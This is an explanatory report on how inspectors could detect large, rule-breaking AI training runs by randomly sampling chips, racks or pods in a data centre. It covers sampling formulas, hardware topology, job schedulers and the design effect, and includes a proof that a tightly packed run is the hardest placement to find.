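# Sampling racks and network domains to detect large AI training runs

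## Inspecting a sample of chips to find a training run

Developers train the largest AI models on thousands of specialised processors, called AI chips, that work together in a data centre for weeks or months. Several proposed laws and treaties would limit such training runs or require permission for them. Enforcers would then have to find out whether a data centre holds a run that breaks the rules, even if most of its chips are doing permitted work. One method is to inspect the chips. A large facility has too many to examine one by one, but an inspector can examine a random sample because a large run occupies a large share of them.

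The rules usually apply above a compute threshold, an amount of calculation beyond which a training run counts as large. Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single step of arithmetic. One proposed US safety rule would start at 10²⁵ FLOPs, which David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts at about a hundredth of what leading models require (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). International proposals go further on enforcement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that seven include on-site inspectors. The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the operator (called the "prover" in some papers) runs the facility.

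Nuclear inspectors have relied on sampling for decades. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) samples declared items of nuclear material at random because it cannot verify every item with perfect sensitivity. The agency usually measures its sampling by the probability of identifying at least one defective item if someone has diverted roughly enough material for a weapon. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) puts the agency's target at 90–95% for the most sensitive material and notes that the returns to further measurements diminish quickly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that auditors can catch diversion of AI chips without checking every chip, because a data centre capable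 of frontier training needs so many of them.

### Shavit's proposal

The idea of catching a training run by sampling chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023; Chinchilla is a 2022 language model). Each chip keeps a sparse record of its work. At random moments the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the job and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a large model has too many for one chip, so each chip holds a slice. The firmware also computes a hash of the slice, a short fingerprint that in practice only the original data can produce, and stores the hash where the operator cannot alter it. The timing has to be random because an operator who knew when the next snapshot was due could swap in harmless weights just before it.

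The operator keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. When the verifier selects a chip, either an inspector goes to the facility or the operator ships the server that holds the chip to a neutral site. The inspector confirms the serial number, reads the stored hashes and looks for physical signs of tampering. The operator must then produce the matching transcript for each hash, and a small computing cluster that both sides trust re-runs parts of the training to check whether it produces weights that match the hash. A genuine transcript shows how large the run was and what went into it. If the operator doesn't provide a transcript, the verifier treats its absence as grounds for suspicion.

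The verifier therefore needs to sample only one chip from the run, because any slice of the weights leads to the transcript of the entire run, and a chip with a disabled logger is also incriminating. All the sample sizes below depend on this single-hit assumption.

Nobody can yet carry out such an inspection in full. Shavit left the transcript check as an open problem, along with the difficulty of telling training apart from other heavy computing such as climate modelling. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still found unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges in on-chip logging. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026), David (in Somerville) described the technical tools for verification as not ready to deploy. However, the arithmetic of sampling is the same for any tool that can tell a chip used in the run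 from one that was not.

### The sampling formula

Shavit asks how many chips, s, the verifier must inspect in each monitoring period to catch a run with probability p. The answer is

s ≥ [ log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − (H ÷ aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))) ] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- H is the size of the run in FLOPs;
- a is the number of FLOPs that one chip can perform in a day;
- T is the length of the run in days;
- C is the number of chips the operator owns;
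- f is the average number of snapshots a chip saves per day;
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days, which is also the longest delay the verifier will accept between the end of a run and its discovery;
- e is the constant 2.718.

In the formula, H ÷ aT is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days if each worked at full speed throughout. Real runs don't reach full speed, so they need more chips and are easier to find. Dividing that number by C gives the share of the operator's stock that the run needs. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a chip has saved at least one snapshot during a monitoring period. Multiplying this chance by that share gives the chance that a chip drawn at random is incriminating. The last factor, Tₘ ÷ T, lowers the quota for each period because a long run has to escape detection in several rounds of inspection.

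A snapshot from the first H FLOPs of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there and stayed within the rule. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers runs that reach at least 2H FLOPs. A verifier who wants to catch runs earlier can set H lower.

Shavit's table of examples includes a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, in 2023 a projection of future training. On Nvidia's H100 chip it takes 1.47 million chip-days, or about 4,030 chips for a year. If the operator owns 100,000 H100s, that is 4% of them. With one snapshot every ten days on average and a monitoring period of 30 days, about 95% of the chips in the run will hold a snapshot, and the verifier needs about 60 inspections a year, or five a month, for a 90% chance of a hit. (The table's caption gives T as 30 days, but its figures come out only if 30 days is the monitoring period and the run lasts a year.)

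Sixty inspections are enough for a stock of 100,000 chips almost entirely because the run is large. For a run of 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOPs in the same stock, the table gives 771 inspections a year. For a run the size of GPT-3, a 2020 model that ten H100s could train in a year, it gives 24,300, about a quarter of the stock. A bigger stock also requires more inspections. Among ten million chips, the run that took 60 inspections takes about 6,000.

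Shavit also calculated that catching runs of 10²⁵ FLOPs worldwide would take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require 232 inspectors if each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 active inspectors in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a later estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would double the number of inspectors needed if the speed per chip were the same.

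### The baseline

Shavit's derivation treats each inspection as the toss of a weighted coin: every draw has the same chance of a hit, whatever the earlier draws turned up. Without the snapshots and the monitoring periods, what remains is a much shorter formula. Let q be the run share, the fraction of the facility's chips that take part in the run. One chip drawn at random misses the run with probability 1 − q, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

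(1 − q)ⁿ

If the run uses 10% of the chips, the probability that 22 draws all miss it is 0.9²², or just under 0.10. The chance of detecting the run is therefore 90% with 22 draws and 99% with 44.

| Run share q | Draws for 90% detection | Draws for 99% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7 | 13 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
| 4% | 57 | 113 |
| 1% | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,603 |

For small shares, the first column of results is close to 2.3 ÷ q and the second to 4.6 ÷ q. The number of draws does not depend on the size of the facility, so finding a run on a tenth of the chips takes 22 draws whether the building holds 10,000 chips or a million.

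The formula describes an inspector who might draw the same chip twice. A real inspector would not, so the exact calculation uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes sampling without replacement. Bevill and colleagues describe this calculation for nuclear material. For 22 draws among 100,000 chips, the two results differ only in the fifth decimal place, and the exact one is more favourable to the verifier. The IAEA uses a different approximation. Krieger and Burr found in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the exact method reduces the sample by at most three items in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

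Imperfect inspection has a slightly larger effect. If only 95% of the chips in the run hold a snapshot, the chance of a hit per draw falls from q to 0.95q, and the number of draws needed rises from 22 to 24. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) includes a similar allowance, since its inspecting spacecraft detects a nuclear warhead on a satellite only with a certain probability. In the baseline, the inspector recognises every chip from the run.

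The formula also assumes that the sample is drawn honestly. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) studies audits of private datasets, where the same arithmetic applies, and shows how much an owner gains by controlling the draw. If a dataset of 1,000 items contains ten bad ones and the auditor inspects a random 100, the owner escapes detection with probability 0.35. An owner who can secretly draw five samples and present the most favorable one escapes with probability 0.88. The paper proposes fixing the list of items first, then picking the sample with a public source of randomness that neither side controls. A verifier of chips would likewise need the list of chips to be fixed before the sample is drawn.

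The list of chips is a harder problem, because sampling can only reveal runs on chips that are listed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would build the list partly by having national authorities require reports of every cluster larger than 16 H100s. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose that the US export-control agency set up a central registry of chips by serial number. The agency could then check random entries on site, or require the owner to send a chosen chip to a nearby embassy within a day or two. No such registry exists yet, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

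Serial numbers are not proof either, because labels can be copied. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied labels, while the real machines had gone to China. Inspectors therefore have to test that each sampled chip works.

### Chips that sit together

The baseline calculation ignores where chips are located. Location doesn't matter when the verifier draws single chips from a complete list, because the chance of missing the run, (1 − q)ⁿ, is the same whether the run fills one corner of the building or uses every tenth chip. But chips are grouped into servers and racks, and a large run tends to fill neighbouring hardware. An inspector who has opened a rack can examine dozens of chips with little extra effort, but they are not independent samples, since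 the others probably belong to the run if the first one does and probably don't if it doesn't.

Shavit notes that a visit may be cost-effective when one facility holds several of the sampled chips, but leaves checking how the operator had wired the chips together out of scope. He also finds that an operator gains little by stretching a run over more time or spreading it over more chips, but this result is based on the number of chips and doesn't account for where they are.

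That leaves two questions open. Does sampling whole racks or larger groups work better than sampling single chips? And if the verifier samples groups, can the operator hide a run by splitting it across many of them?

All the calculations that follow use a hypothetical facility with 100,800 AI chips in 1,400 racks of 72, the number in Nvidia's NVL72 rack. The verifier is looking for a run that uses 10,080 of the chips, so q is 10% and the baseline is 22 draws for 90% detection or 44 for 99%. If the run's chips were H100s working at full speed for a year, they would perform about 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, well above the proposed US threshold and about a third of what training a leading model takes. The run could be packed into 140 racks, leaving the other 1,260 untouched, or spread as evenly as possible across all 1,400, with seven or eight of its chips in each.

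## Racks, pods and how training jobs are placed in them

A training run could in principle use any 10,080 chips in the building, but the operator has less choice in practice because the chips exchange data throughout the run and the links between them get slower with distance. Engineers divide the work so that the parts that exchange the most data run closest together, and the software that assigns jobs to hardware keeps them close where possible.

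### From the chip to the building

The node, or tray, is the smallest unit that a technician can easily pull out of a rack. It is a server that usually holds four or eight AI chips. Eight was the standard for a long time. *COMPASS-ABS* (Zhou and Wu, 2026) traces this standard to Nvidia's DGX-1 server and lists AMD, Intel, Huawei and Meta among the companies that adopted it.

The next level is the scale-up domain, the group of chips that share the fastest links. In older servers, this was the eight chips of a single node. Nvidia's NVL72 extended it to a whole rack. The current version, Vera Rubin NVL72, has 18 trays of four chips, and the server maker Supermicro began shipping it in September 2026, according to ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026). Nvidia gives each chip 3 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth to the rest of the rack,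 but only 0.45 TB/s to the network outside it.

The fastest links stop at the edge of the rack because copper cable has a short reach. *The Hot Chip is a Rack* (Helms, Vallis and colleagues, 2025) explains that plain copper cable is the cheapest and most reliable way to connect chips, but it reaches only about a metre at current signal speeds. Optical links can cross a building, but they cost more, use more power and fail more often.

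Nvidia plans larger domains. Its Kyber rack would hold 144 chips, and the NVL576 would link eight racks optically. In July 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis said that manufacturing problems with a circuit board had delayed Kyber to 2028 (James, *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028*, 2026). Nvidia denied the delay, according to *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026). SemiAnalysis also expected the NVL576 to arrive late or only in small numbers (龙, *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料*, 2026).

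AMD's competing rack, Helios, also has 72 chips. It was in full production by July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026). In early December, the server maker HPE was still preparing to ship its version, according to EconoTimes' *HPE Among First to Ship AMD Helios Racks Globally With Juniper Networking*.

Huawei and Google build scale-up domains that cover many racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 uses optical links throughout. In 2025 Huawei announced a much larger system, the Atlas 950, for release at the end of 2026. Google's AI chips, called TPUs, link directly to their neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, which can extend over a whole hall. Google calls the grid a pod, but it works as a scale-up domain.

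| System | Chips in one scale-up domain | Racks in one domain |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip server | 8 | Part of one |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72, AMD Helios | 72 | 1 |
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | 16 |
| Huawei Atlas 950 (announced) | 8,192 | 160 |
| Google Ironwood TPU (2025) | 9,216 | 144 |

On Nvidia and AMD hardware, the level above the domain is the pod, a group of racks with its own fast network. Pods vary in size. According to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Enters Full Production*, Nvidia's standard design, the DGX SuperPOD, has eight Vera Rubin racks, for a total of 576 chips. The hypothetical facility of 1,400 racks would have 175 of these pods.

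NVIDIA puts about 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100-megawatt site, so the hypothetical facility would need roughly 250 megawatts. The network isn't equally fast across so many chips. Helms and colleagues give an example in which each chip can send 0.2 TB/s within a group of about 16,000 chips but much less beyond it.

### Meta's 24,576-chip cluster

Few companies publish the layout of their clusters, but Meta did so for the one on which it trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024. Meta built two clusters of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips each, one with an Ethernet network and one with InfiniBand, a type of network used in supercomputing. It trained the model on the Ethernet cluster.

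Lockwood, in a set of notes on the system, breaks it down as follows:

- Each node has 8 chips, which form a scale-up domain.
- Each rack has 2 nodes, or 16 chips.
- Each pod has 192 racks, or 3,072 chips.
- The cluster has 8 pods, or 24,576 chips.

Within a pod, every chip can send data to any other at the full speed of its network port. Between pods, the links can carry only a seventh of the traffic the chips could produce (7:1 oversubscription). An H100 can send about 450 gigabytes per second (GB/s) to the other chips in its node and 50 GB/s to the rest of its pod. If all the chips in a pod sent data to other pods at once, each would get about 7 GB/s.

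Meta's *Scheduling and Sharding Considerations for Network Efficiency* (2024) says the Llama 3 run used 16,000 chips, about two-thirds of the cluster. A run of that size needs at least six of the eight pods, so Meta had to choose which of the run's traffic would use the slow links between them.

### What the chips send each other

Developers split the work of training across chips in several ways at once, and each way produces a different kind of traffic.

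**Tensor parallelism** splits the calculations inside each layer of the model across a group of chips. Each chip multiplies the same input by its own slice of the layer's weights, and the chips then combine their partial results. They have to wait for the combined result before starting the next calculation, and this happens several times in every layer.

**Expert parallelism** splits a model across chips by placing its experts, the many alternative sub-networks within a layer, on different chips. The model uses only a few experts for each piece of text, so the data has to travel to the right chips and back at every layer that contains experts.

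**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a few consecutive layers of the model. Each group needs to pass only its output to the next group.

**Data parallelism** trains complete copies of the model, each on different data. At the end of every training step, the copies combine their corrections to the weights so they stay identical. In a common variant, each chip stores only part of its copy and fetches the remaining weights shortly before it needs them. Meta used this variant for Llama 3 to help fit the model into the chips' memory. The variant works well even on a slow network, because the chips can fetch the next weights while they are still calculating with the current ones.

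Helms and colleagues describe Megatron-Turing, a 530-billion-parameter model that Microsoft and Nvidia trained in 2021. Each copy of the model ran on 280 chips in 35 nodes. The nodes formed a pipeline, with three layers on each node, and the eight chips in a node split those layers by tensor parallelism. The largest configuration had 12 copies, or 3,360 chips, and took 44 seconds per step.

The traffic can be calculated from the model's dimensions. Each training step covered 1,920 sequences of 2,048 tokens (pieces of words), and the model represented each token by 20,480 two-byte numbers. For tensor parallelism, the chips in a node combined results of that size for each token four times per layer, twice going forward through the model and twice going back, which came to about 280 GB per chip per step. For data parallelism, each chip exchanged corrections for its 1.9 billion parameters, or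 about 7 GB per step.

| Form of parallelism | Traffic per chip and step, Megatron-Turing (calculated) | Bandwidth needed per chip in late 2026 (Helms and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 280 GB | 1,800 GB/s |
| Pipeline | 3 GB | 200 GB/s |
| Data | 7 GB | 10 to 200 GB/s |

Over a link of 25 GB/s, the data-parallel exchange would take about 0.3 seconds of a 44-second step. The tensor-parallel exchange would take 11 seconds, leaving the chips mostly idle during that time. Tensor parallelism is also more sensitive to delay. Helms and colleagues put the tolerable delay for a tensor-parallel message at under a microsecond, while data parallelism can tolerate milliseconds.

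In Meta's Llama 3 run, tensor-parallel groups had to stay within a rack and pipelines within a zone, Meta's term for a pod. Only data-parallel traffic could go between buildings. Methods such as DiLoCo greatly reduce data-parallel traffic by letting copies of the model train separately for many steps.

Meta places expert parallelism between tensor parallelism and the forms that tolerate a slow network. Expert parallelism can also need more chips than an eight-chip node holds. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose experts occupy 64 chips in eight nodes. On eight-chip nodes, this expert traffic has to leave the scale-up domain. A 72-chip rack has room for all 64, and operators who have paid for such racks have good reason to keep the experts inside one.

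A run therefore consists of pieces that are hard to split. The smallest is the tensor-parallel group, which has to be in one domain. The next largest is a complete copy of the model, which should be in one pod if it fits. Different copies can be farther apart.

### How schedulers choose the hardware

On a shared cluster, a program called a scheduler decides which chips each job gets. It usually starts all parts of a training job together or none of them, since the job can't do useful work with parts missing. It also has to account for hardware boundaries, such as those between nodes. In an example from Zhou and Wu, three nodes have three, five and two free chips. A job that needs two groups of four chips, each within a single node, can't start even though ten chips are free, because only one node has room for a group.

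Schedulers therefore try to fill nodes completely. Large jobs make this easy, since they use whole nodes. Zhou and Wu examined two records of real cluster use, in which 30% and 52% of the job parts needed all eight chips of a node and most of the others needed only one. Less than half a percent needed numbers of chips such as three, five or six. Zeng and colleagues report that in clusters of tens of thousands of chips, over 90% of jobs use fewer than eight chips but together take less than a tenth of the computing time, while jobs with 256 chips or more take over half.

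Kant, a system that Zeng and colleagues built at the Chinese company ZTE, is an example of packing above the level of the node. It runs on Kubernetes, widely used software for managing programs on many servers. Kant first looks for a group of nodes that share a leaf switch, the switch closest to them, and then picks nodes within that group. If the job doesn't fit, Kant looks for nodes that share a switch one level up, and so on. It packs small jobs into a few groups to keep other groups empty for large jobs. Where the hardware has scale-up domains larger than a node, it gives expert-parallel jobs entire domains.

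Zeng and colleagues tested the packing on a cluster of 8,000 chips that ran jobs of up to 2,048 chips. The share of partly used nodes fell from an average of 8.5% to below 1%. They also compared the number of nodes and switch groups each job used with the smallest number possible, and estimated training times from the result. Estimated training times improved for every job size except the largest.

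Other schedulers follow similar rules:

- Slurm, which came from supercomputing, has a "block topology" setting for hardware such as the NVL72. The administrator lists the nodes in each block, for example the 18 trays of a rack, and Slurm tries to use as few blocks as possible. A user can also ask for segments of a fixed size, each of which has to fit inside one block.
- Kueue, an add-on that queues jobs for Kubernetes, reads labels that tell it which rack and which larger block each node belongs to. A job can insist on a single rack or block, or merely prefer one.
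- Meta's scheduler, MAST, takes nodes in fixed multiples at every level. Meta's example is two nodes per rack and 128 per data centre.

In Meta's example, two nodes fill a rack, so the run never shares a rack with another job. But 128 nodes are only 1,024 chips, so the rule would let a run of 16,000 chips spread over as many as 16 data centres. To limit traffic on the slow links, Meta (2024) made its scheduler look for the division between zones that cuts the fewest connections.

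### Where the single block breaks up

The rules above suggest that a large run fills one solid block of racks. Several ordinary practices lead to a looser pattern.

Google's hardware is the clearest example of how racks that are neighbours in the network can be far apart on the floor. A TPU v4 pod had 4,096 chips in 64 racks. Copper cables joined the 64 chips inside each rack, and optical fibres ran from the racks to optical circuit switches, which use tiny movable mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. Google can connect any set of racks into a grid by turning the mirrors. A job that needs 16 racks can take any 16 in the pod that are free and working, and the next job may get a different set. Ironwood uses the same method for 144 racks. A run placed this way still fills its racks, but a floor plan would not show which racks are connected for it.

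Spare chips also leave gaps. Tensor-parallel groups usually have two, four or eight chips, and larger groups also tend to be powers of two. The largest power of two that fits in a rack of 72 chips is 64. An operator who builds a run from groups of 64 uses 16 of the 18 trays in each rack, and the other two can replace failed trays or do other work. In Slurm, a segment size of 16 nodes has this effect.

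Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training the largest Llama 3 model, and it keeps spare capacity in the cluster so that a job can restart quickly after a failure. If the spare node is in another rack or pod, a small part of the run moves there. Over several months, this could move some of the run outside its original block, but it is unlikely to move most of it. The Llama 3 run used about 2,000 nodes, so even if every interruption in those 54 days had permanently moved one node's work to a distant pod, about four-fifths of the run would have stayed in place.

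Reinforcement learning could change the pattern more. In this kind of training, the model writes answers to problems, a grader scores them, and a trainer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely. Much of the hardware only generates answers. It is divided into workers, which are groups of chips that each run a full copy of the model. The chips within a worker have to be close together, but workers don't need to communicate with each other. They only send finished text to the trainer and occasionally receive new weights, so an operator can put the trainer in one pod and the workers wherever there is room.

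Schedulers may even spread a job's workers out on purpose. Kant places small text-generation services on different nodes so that one failure can't stop them all, although it keeps them within a reserved zone. Zeng and colleagues describe this policy for services that answer users, but a scheduler could easily treat the workers of a training run the same way.

Sometimes a job gets only part of a rack because the rest is already taken. Meta designed its first routing method for jobs that filled whole racks, but a job often had just one of the two nodes in a rack, which caused congestion and slowed training. Meta doubled the capacity of the links out of each rack and later changed the routing, and both changes reduced the slowdown from partly filled racks.

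### How full the run's racks and pods are

A verifier can summarize a run's placement by its within-domain share, w, which is the number of chips in the run divided by the total number of chips in the domains it touches. The same measure works for nodes, racks and pods.

Even perfect packing doesn't always give a w of 1, because the last domain may be only partly full. If a run needs K chips and each domain holds m, the run touches at least K ÷ m domains, rounded up to a whole number, and

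w = K ÷ (m × number of domains touched)

The hypothetical run of 10,080 chips fills exactly 140 racks of 72, so w is 1 for racks. In pods of 576 chips, it needs 17.5 pods and so touches 18, and w is 0.97. In pods the size of Meta's, it touches four, and w is 0.82. In Ironwood pods, it fills one and uses less than a tenth of a second, so w averages 0.55 across the two. Larger domains therefore tend to have a lower w, even when the operator packs the run as tightly as possible.

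| Level | Likely w for a run of 10,080 chips | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Node (4 or 8 chips) | Close to 1 | Inferred from the demand for whole nodes and from Kant's measurements of partly used nodes |
| Rack of two 8-chip nodes | 0.5 to 1 | Meta observed half-filled racks but gave no frequency |
| Rack of 72 chips | 0.89 to 1 | Inferred; the lower figure is 64 chips out of 72 |
| Pod of 576 chips | 0.88 to 0.97 | Calculated for tight packing, with and without two spare trays per rack |
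| Pod of 3,072 chips | Up to 0.82 | Calculated for tight packing |
| Whole facility (100,800 chips) | 0.10 | The run share, q |

No published measurement gives w directly for a large training run at any of these levels. Kant's figure comes closest, but it counts a node as full even when two jobs share it, and it covers all jobs on the cluster, not just large ones. The estimate for nodes is still fairly safe because tensor parallelism gives every operator a strong reason to assign a whole node to one job. The estimates for pods are much weaker, because a run with many text-generation workers, or with copies of the model in different pods, could have a far lower w there and still train well.

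All of this evidence also comes from operators who wanted speed and had no reason to hide their runs. An operator who expects inspections might accept a slower run to lower w.

But a lower w also spreads the run across more domains, so it doesn't necessarily help that operator. With 64 chips per rack instead of 72, the hypothetical run occupies 158 racks rather than 140, and an inspector choosing racks at random is slightly more likely to pick one of them.

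## Whole racks compared with single chips

Suppose the operator has packed the run of 10,080 chips into 140 of the facility's 1,400 racks. An inspector who picks a rack at random picks one of the 140 with probability 140 ÷ 1,400, or 10%. A single chip drawn at random from the whole building also has a 10% chance of belonging to the run, so both methods need 22 draws for 90% detection. But 22 chips take 22 readings, and 22 whole racks take 1,584. (A reading is whatever the inspector has to do to tell whether one chip took part in the run.)

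The extra readings are wasted because the first chip in a packed rack already gives the answer for the other 71. Sampling whole racks doesn't reduce walking either. Twenty-two chips drawn at random nearly always lie in 21 or 22 different racks, so an inspector sampling single chips opens about as many rack doors as one sampling whole racks.

Sampling larger groups wastes even more readings. The packed run uses chips in 18 of the 175 pods, each with 576 chips. An inspector would need to examine about 20 whole pods, which takes more than 11,000 readings, to have a 90% chance of detecting the run.

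### The design effect

*Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* distinguishes two ways of sampling clusters, or groups. One-stage cluster sampling measures every member of the chosen clusters, while two-stage sampling measures only a random selection of members from each. Reading whole racks is one-stage sampling, with each rack as a cluster.

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced a measure of how much clustering costs, the design effect, in 1965. Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, define it as a ratio of two variances. The variance of an estimate is a measure of how much it would change from one random sample to the next. The design effect divides the variance under the actual design by the variance under simple random sampling with the same number of units. For a sample that takes m units from each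 chosen cluster, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the members of a cluster are. Dividing the number of units by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of units drawn singly that would be just as informative.

In household surveys, ρ is usually small. Kalton and colleagues put it near zero for age and sex, since every village has people of all ages and both sexes, and at 0.03 to 0.05 for many other characteristics. Their example of a high value is access to a clinic in the village. Either everyone there has it or nobody does, so asking a second villager adds no information.

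A packed run is like the clinic example because every rack is either entirely in the run or entirely outside it. ρ is therefore 1, and the design effect for racks of 72 is 1 + 71 × 1 = 72. The 1,584 readings in 22 racks have an effective sample size of 1,584 ÷ 72 = 22.

No published work appears to apply the design effect to AI chips, so the figures for racks are new calculations with standard formulas. If the run takes the same share w of every rack it touches, the correlation is

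ρ = [ (wm − 1) ÷ (m − 1) − q ] ÷ (1 − q)

For a run that fills half of each rack it touches, ρ is 0.44 and the design effect is 32. For a run spread as evenly as possible over all 1,400 racks, ρ falls just below zero and the design effect is close to zero, because the run uses nearly the same share of chips in each rack as in the whole building. Kalton and colleagues consider a negative ρ possible in theory but unlikely in practice. An operator could produce one by spreading a run evenly, whereas households don't arrange themselves that way.

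The design effect describes how well a sample estimates the run's share of the building, which is slightly different from how likely the sample is to include one of the run's chips. For a packed run, the two measures give exactly the same answer. For other placements, the design effect is only a guide, and the detection probabilities have to be calculated directly.

Election auditors also choose between sampling single ballots and whole batches, and using batches can mean checking many more ballots. Stark (2023) calculates that an audit of a presidential election in California could need to check about 70 ballots statewide if it sampled them individually, or about 26,700 if it sampled whole batches. Both figures assume that the reported results are accurate and that the audit may have at most a 5% chance of approving a wrong outcome. In Georgia in 2022, auditors tabulated more than 231,000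 ballot cards, while Stark's method would have needed about 1,300. The ratios don't carry over to chips, because these audits test a vote count rather than search for one incriminating item.

However, Verified Voting's *Risk-Limiting Audit Methods* (2020) points out that when auditors sample single ballots, observers may find it harder to confirm that the right one was pulled from a batch, and suggests printing a serial number on each ballot. Similarly, a cheating operator could swap one tray more easily than a whole rack, so the inspector would have to watch the tray come out of the chosen slot as well as check its serial number.

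### One chip from each rack

The smallest two-stage sample takes one chip from each chosen rack. To find the run this way, the inspector has to pick a rack that the run touches and then pick one of the run's chips inside it. The probability is

(fraction of racks touched) × w = q

The product is always q, however the operator arranges the run in the building, because spreading it over more racks raises one factor and lowers the other in proportion. If the run fills 10% of the racks, the product is 10% × 1. If it half-fills 20% of them, the product is 20% × 0.5. If it takes up a tenth of every rack, the product is 100% × 0.1.

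Reading more than one chip in a rack helps only if the rack is partly filled. The table shows how many racks the inspector has to open to have a 90% chance of detecting the hypothetical run, depending on how many chips the inspector reads in each.

| Placement of the run | w | Racks touched | Racks needed, 1 chip each | Racks needed, 5 chips each | Racks needed, all 72 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
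| Packed | 1 | 140 | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| 64 chips in nearly every rack used | 0.89 | 158 | 22 | 20 | 20 |
| Half of each rack used | 0.5 | 280 | 22 | 11 | 11 |
| Spread evenly | 0.1 | 1,400 | 22 | 5 | 1 |

When w is 0.5, reading every chip in each sampled rack cuts the number of racks the inspector needs from 22 to 11. Reading five random chips per rack also requires only 11 racks, but takes 55 readings instead of 792, because the chance that all five chips from a half-filled rack are outside the run is less than 3%. When spare trays leave a rack 89% full, reading every chip saves the inspector only two racks.

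The plan with one chip per rack takes the fewest readings in every row. The other plans require fewer visits, but the reduction is large only if the operator has spread the run thinly.

This assumes that the racks are the same size. If they aren't, and every rack has an equal chance of selection, a developer can make a run harder to find by putting it in the larger racks. Suppose half of the 100,800 chips are in 700 racks of 72 and the other half in 3,150 older racks of 16. A run packed into 140 of the large racks still uses 10% of the chips but occupies only 3.6% of the racks, so the inspector would need 63 draws instead of 22. Household surveys avoid this problem, as Kalton and colleagues explain, by selecting areas with probability proportional to their estimated population. An inspector can do the same by giving a rack of 72 chips 4.5 times the chance of a rack of 16.

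### Why packed placement is the worst case

The table suggests that a packed run is the hardest to find, however many chips each rack holds. This can be proved in a few steps.

1. Let wᵢ be the share of the chips in rack i that belong to the run. It is zero for racks that the run doesn't touch. Since the racks are the same size, the average of wᵢ over all the racks is q.
2. The inspector picks a rack at random and reads k chips in it. The first of these chips belongs to the run with probability wᵢ.
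3. The other k − 1 chips can add to the chance of a hit but can't reduce it. The chance of finding the run in rack i is therefore at least wᵢ.
4. Averaged over all the racks, the chance of a hit per draw is at least q, and n independent draws miss the run with probability (1 − q)ⁿ at most.
5. If the run is packed, every wᵢ is 0 or 1 and the extra chips never change the result. The chance of a hit is then exactly q, the lowest value that step 4 allows.

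If k is 1, all placements are equally hard to find. If k is larger, any placement with partly filled racks is easier to find than a packed one.

A verifier can therefore use the baseline formula without knowing how the operator placed the run. The worst case, a packed run, is also the usual one. A verifier who relied on a lower w could make a serious mistake, because reading one whole rack is certain to expose an evenly spread run but exposes a packed run only 10% of the time.

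The proof also shows that an operator who packs a run instead of spreading it makes the inspector's extra readings useless, but can't push the chance of a hit per draw below q.

### When the evidence is patchy

So far, we have assumed that every chip in the run carries evidence. In Shavit's scheme, a chip carries none until it has saved its first snapshot, and in his examples he assumes an average of only 0.1 snapshots per day. He wants snapshots to be rare because each one briefly freezes a chip, which may force the other chips in the run to wait.

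After five days of use, a chip has saved at least one snapshot with probability 1 − e^(−0.1 × 5), or 39%. An inspection might find chips in this state if it came early in a run, or if the operator kept moving the run to fresh racks. (Moving doesn't help the operator overall, because it exposes more chips to the sample.)

A random chip now has a 0.10 × 0.39, or 3.9%, chance of holding an incriminating snapshot. If the inspector reads one chip per rack, 90% detection takes 58 racks. Reading a second chip from the same rack now helps, because it may have saved a snapshot even if the first one didn't. Five chips from a packed rack in the run contain at least one snapshot with probability 1 − 0.61⁵, or 92%. Reading five chips per rack therefore raises the chance of a hit per rack to 9.2%, so 24 racks are enough for 90% detection.

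The effort a search takes depends on the number of racks reached and the number of readings taken. Let c be the effort of reaching a rack, measured in readings. The single-chip plan then takes 58(c + 1), and the five-chip plan takes 24(c + 5). These are equal when 34c = 62, so the five-chip plan takes less effort once reaching a rack takes more than about 1.8 readings' worth.

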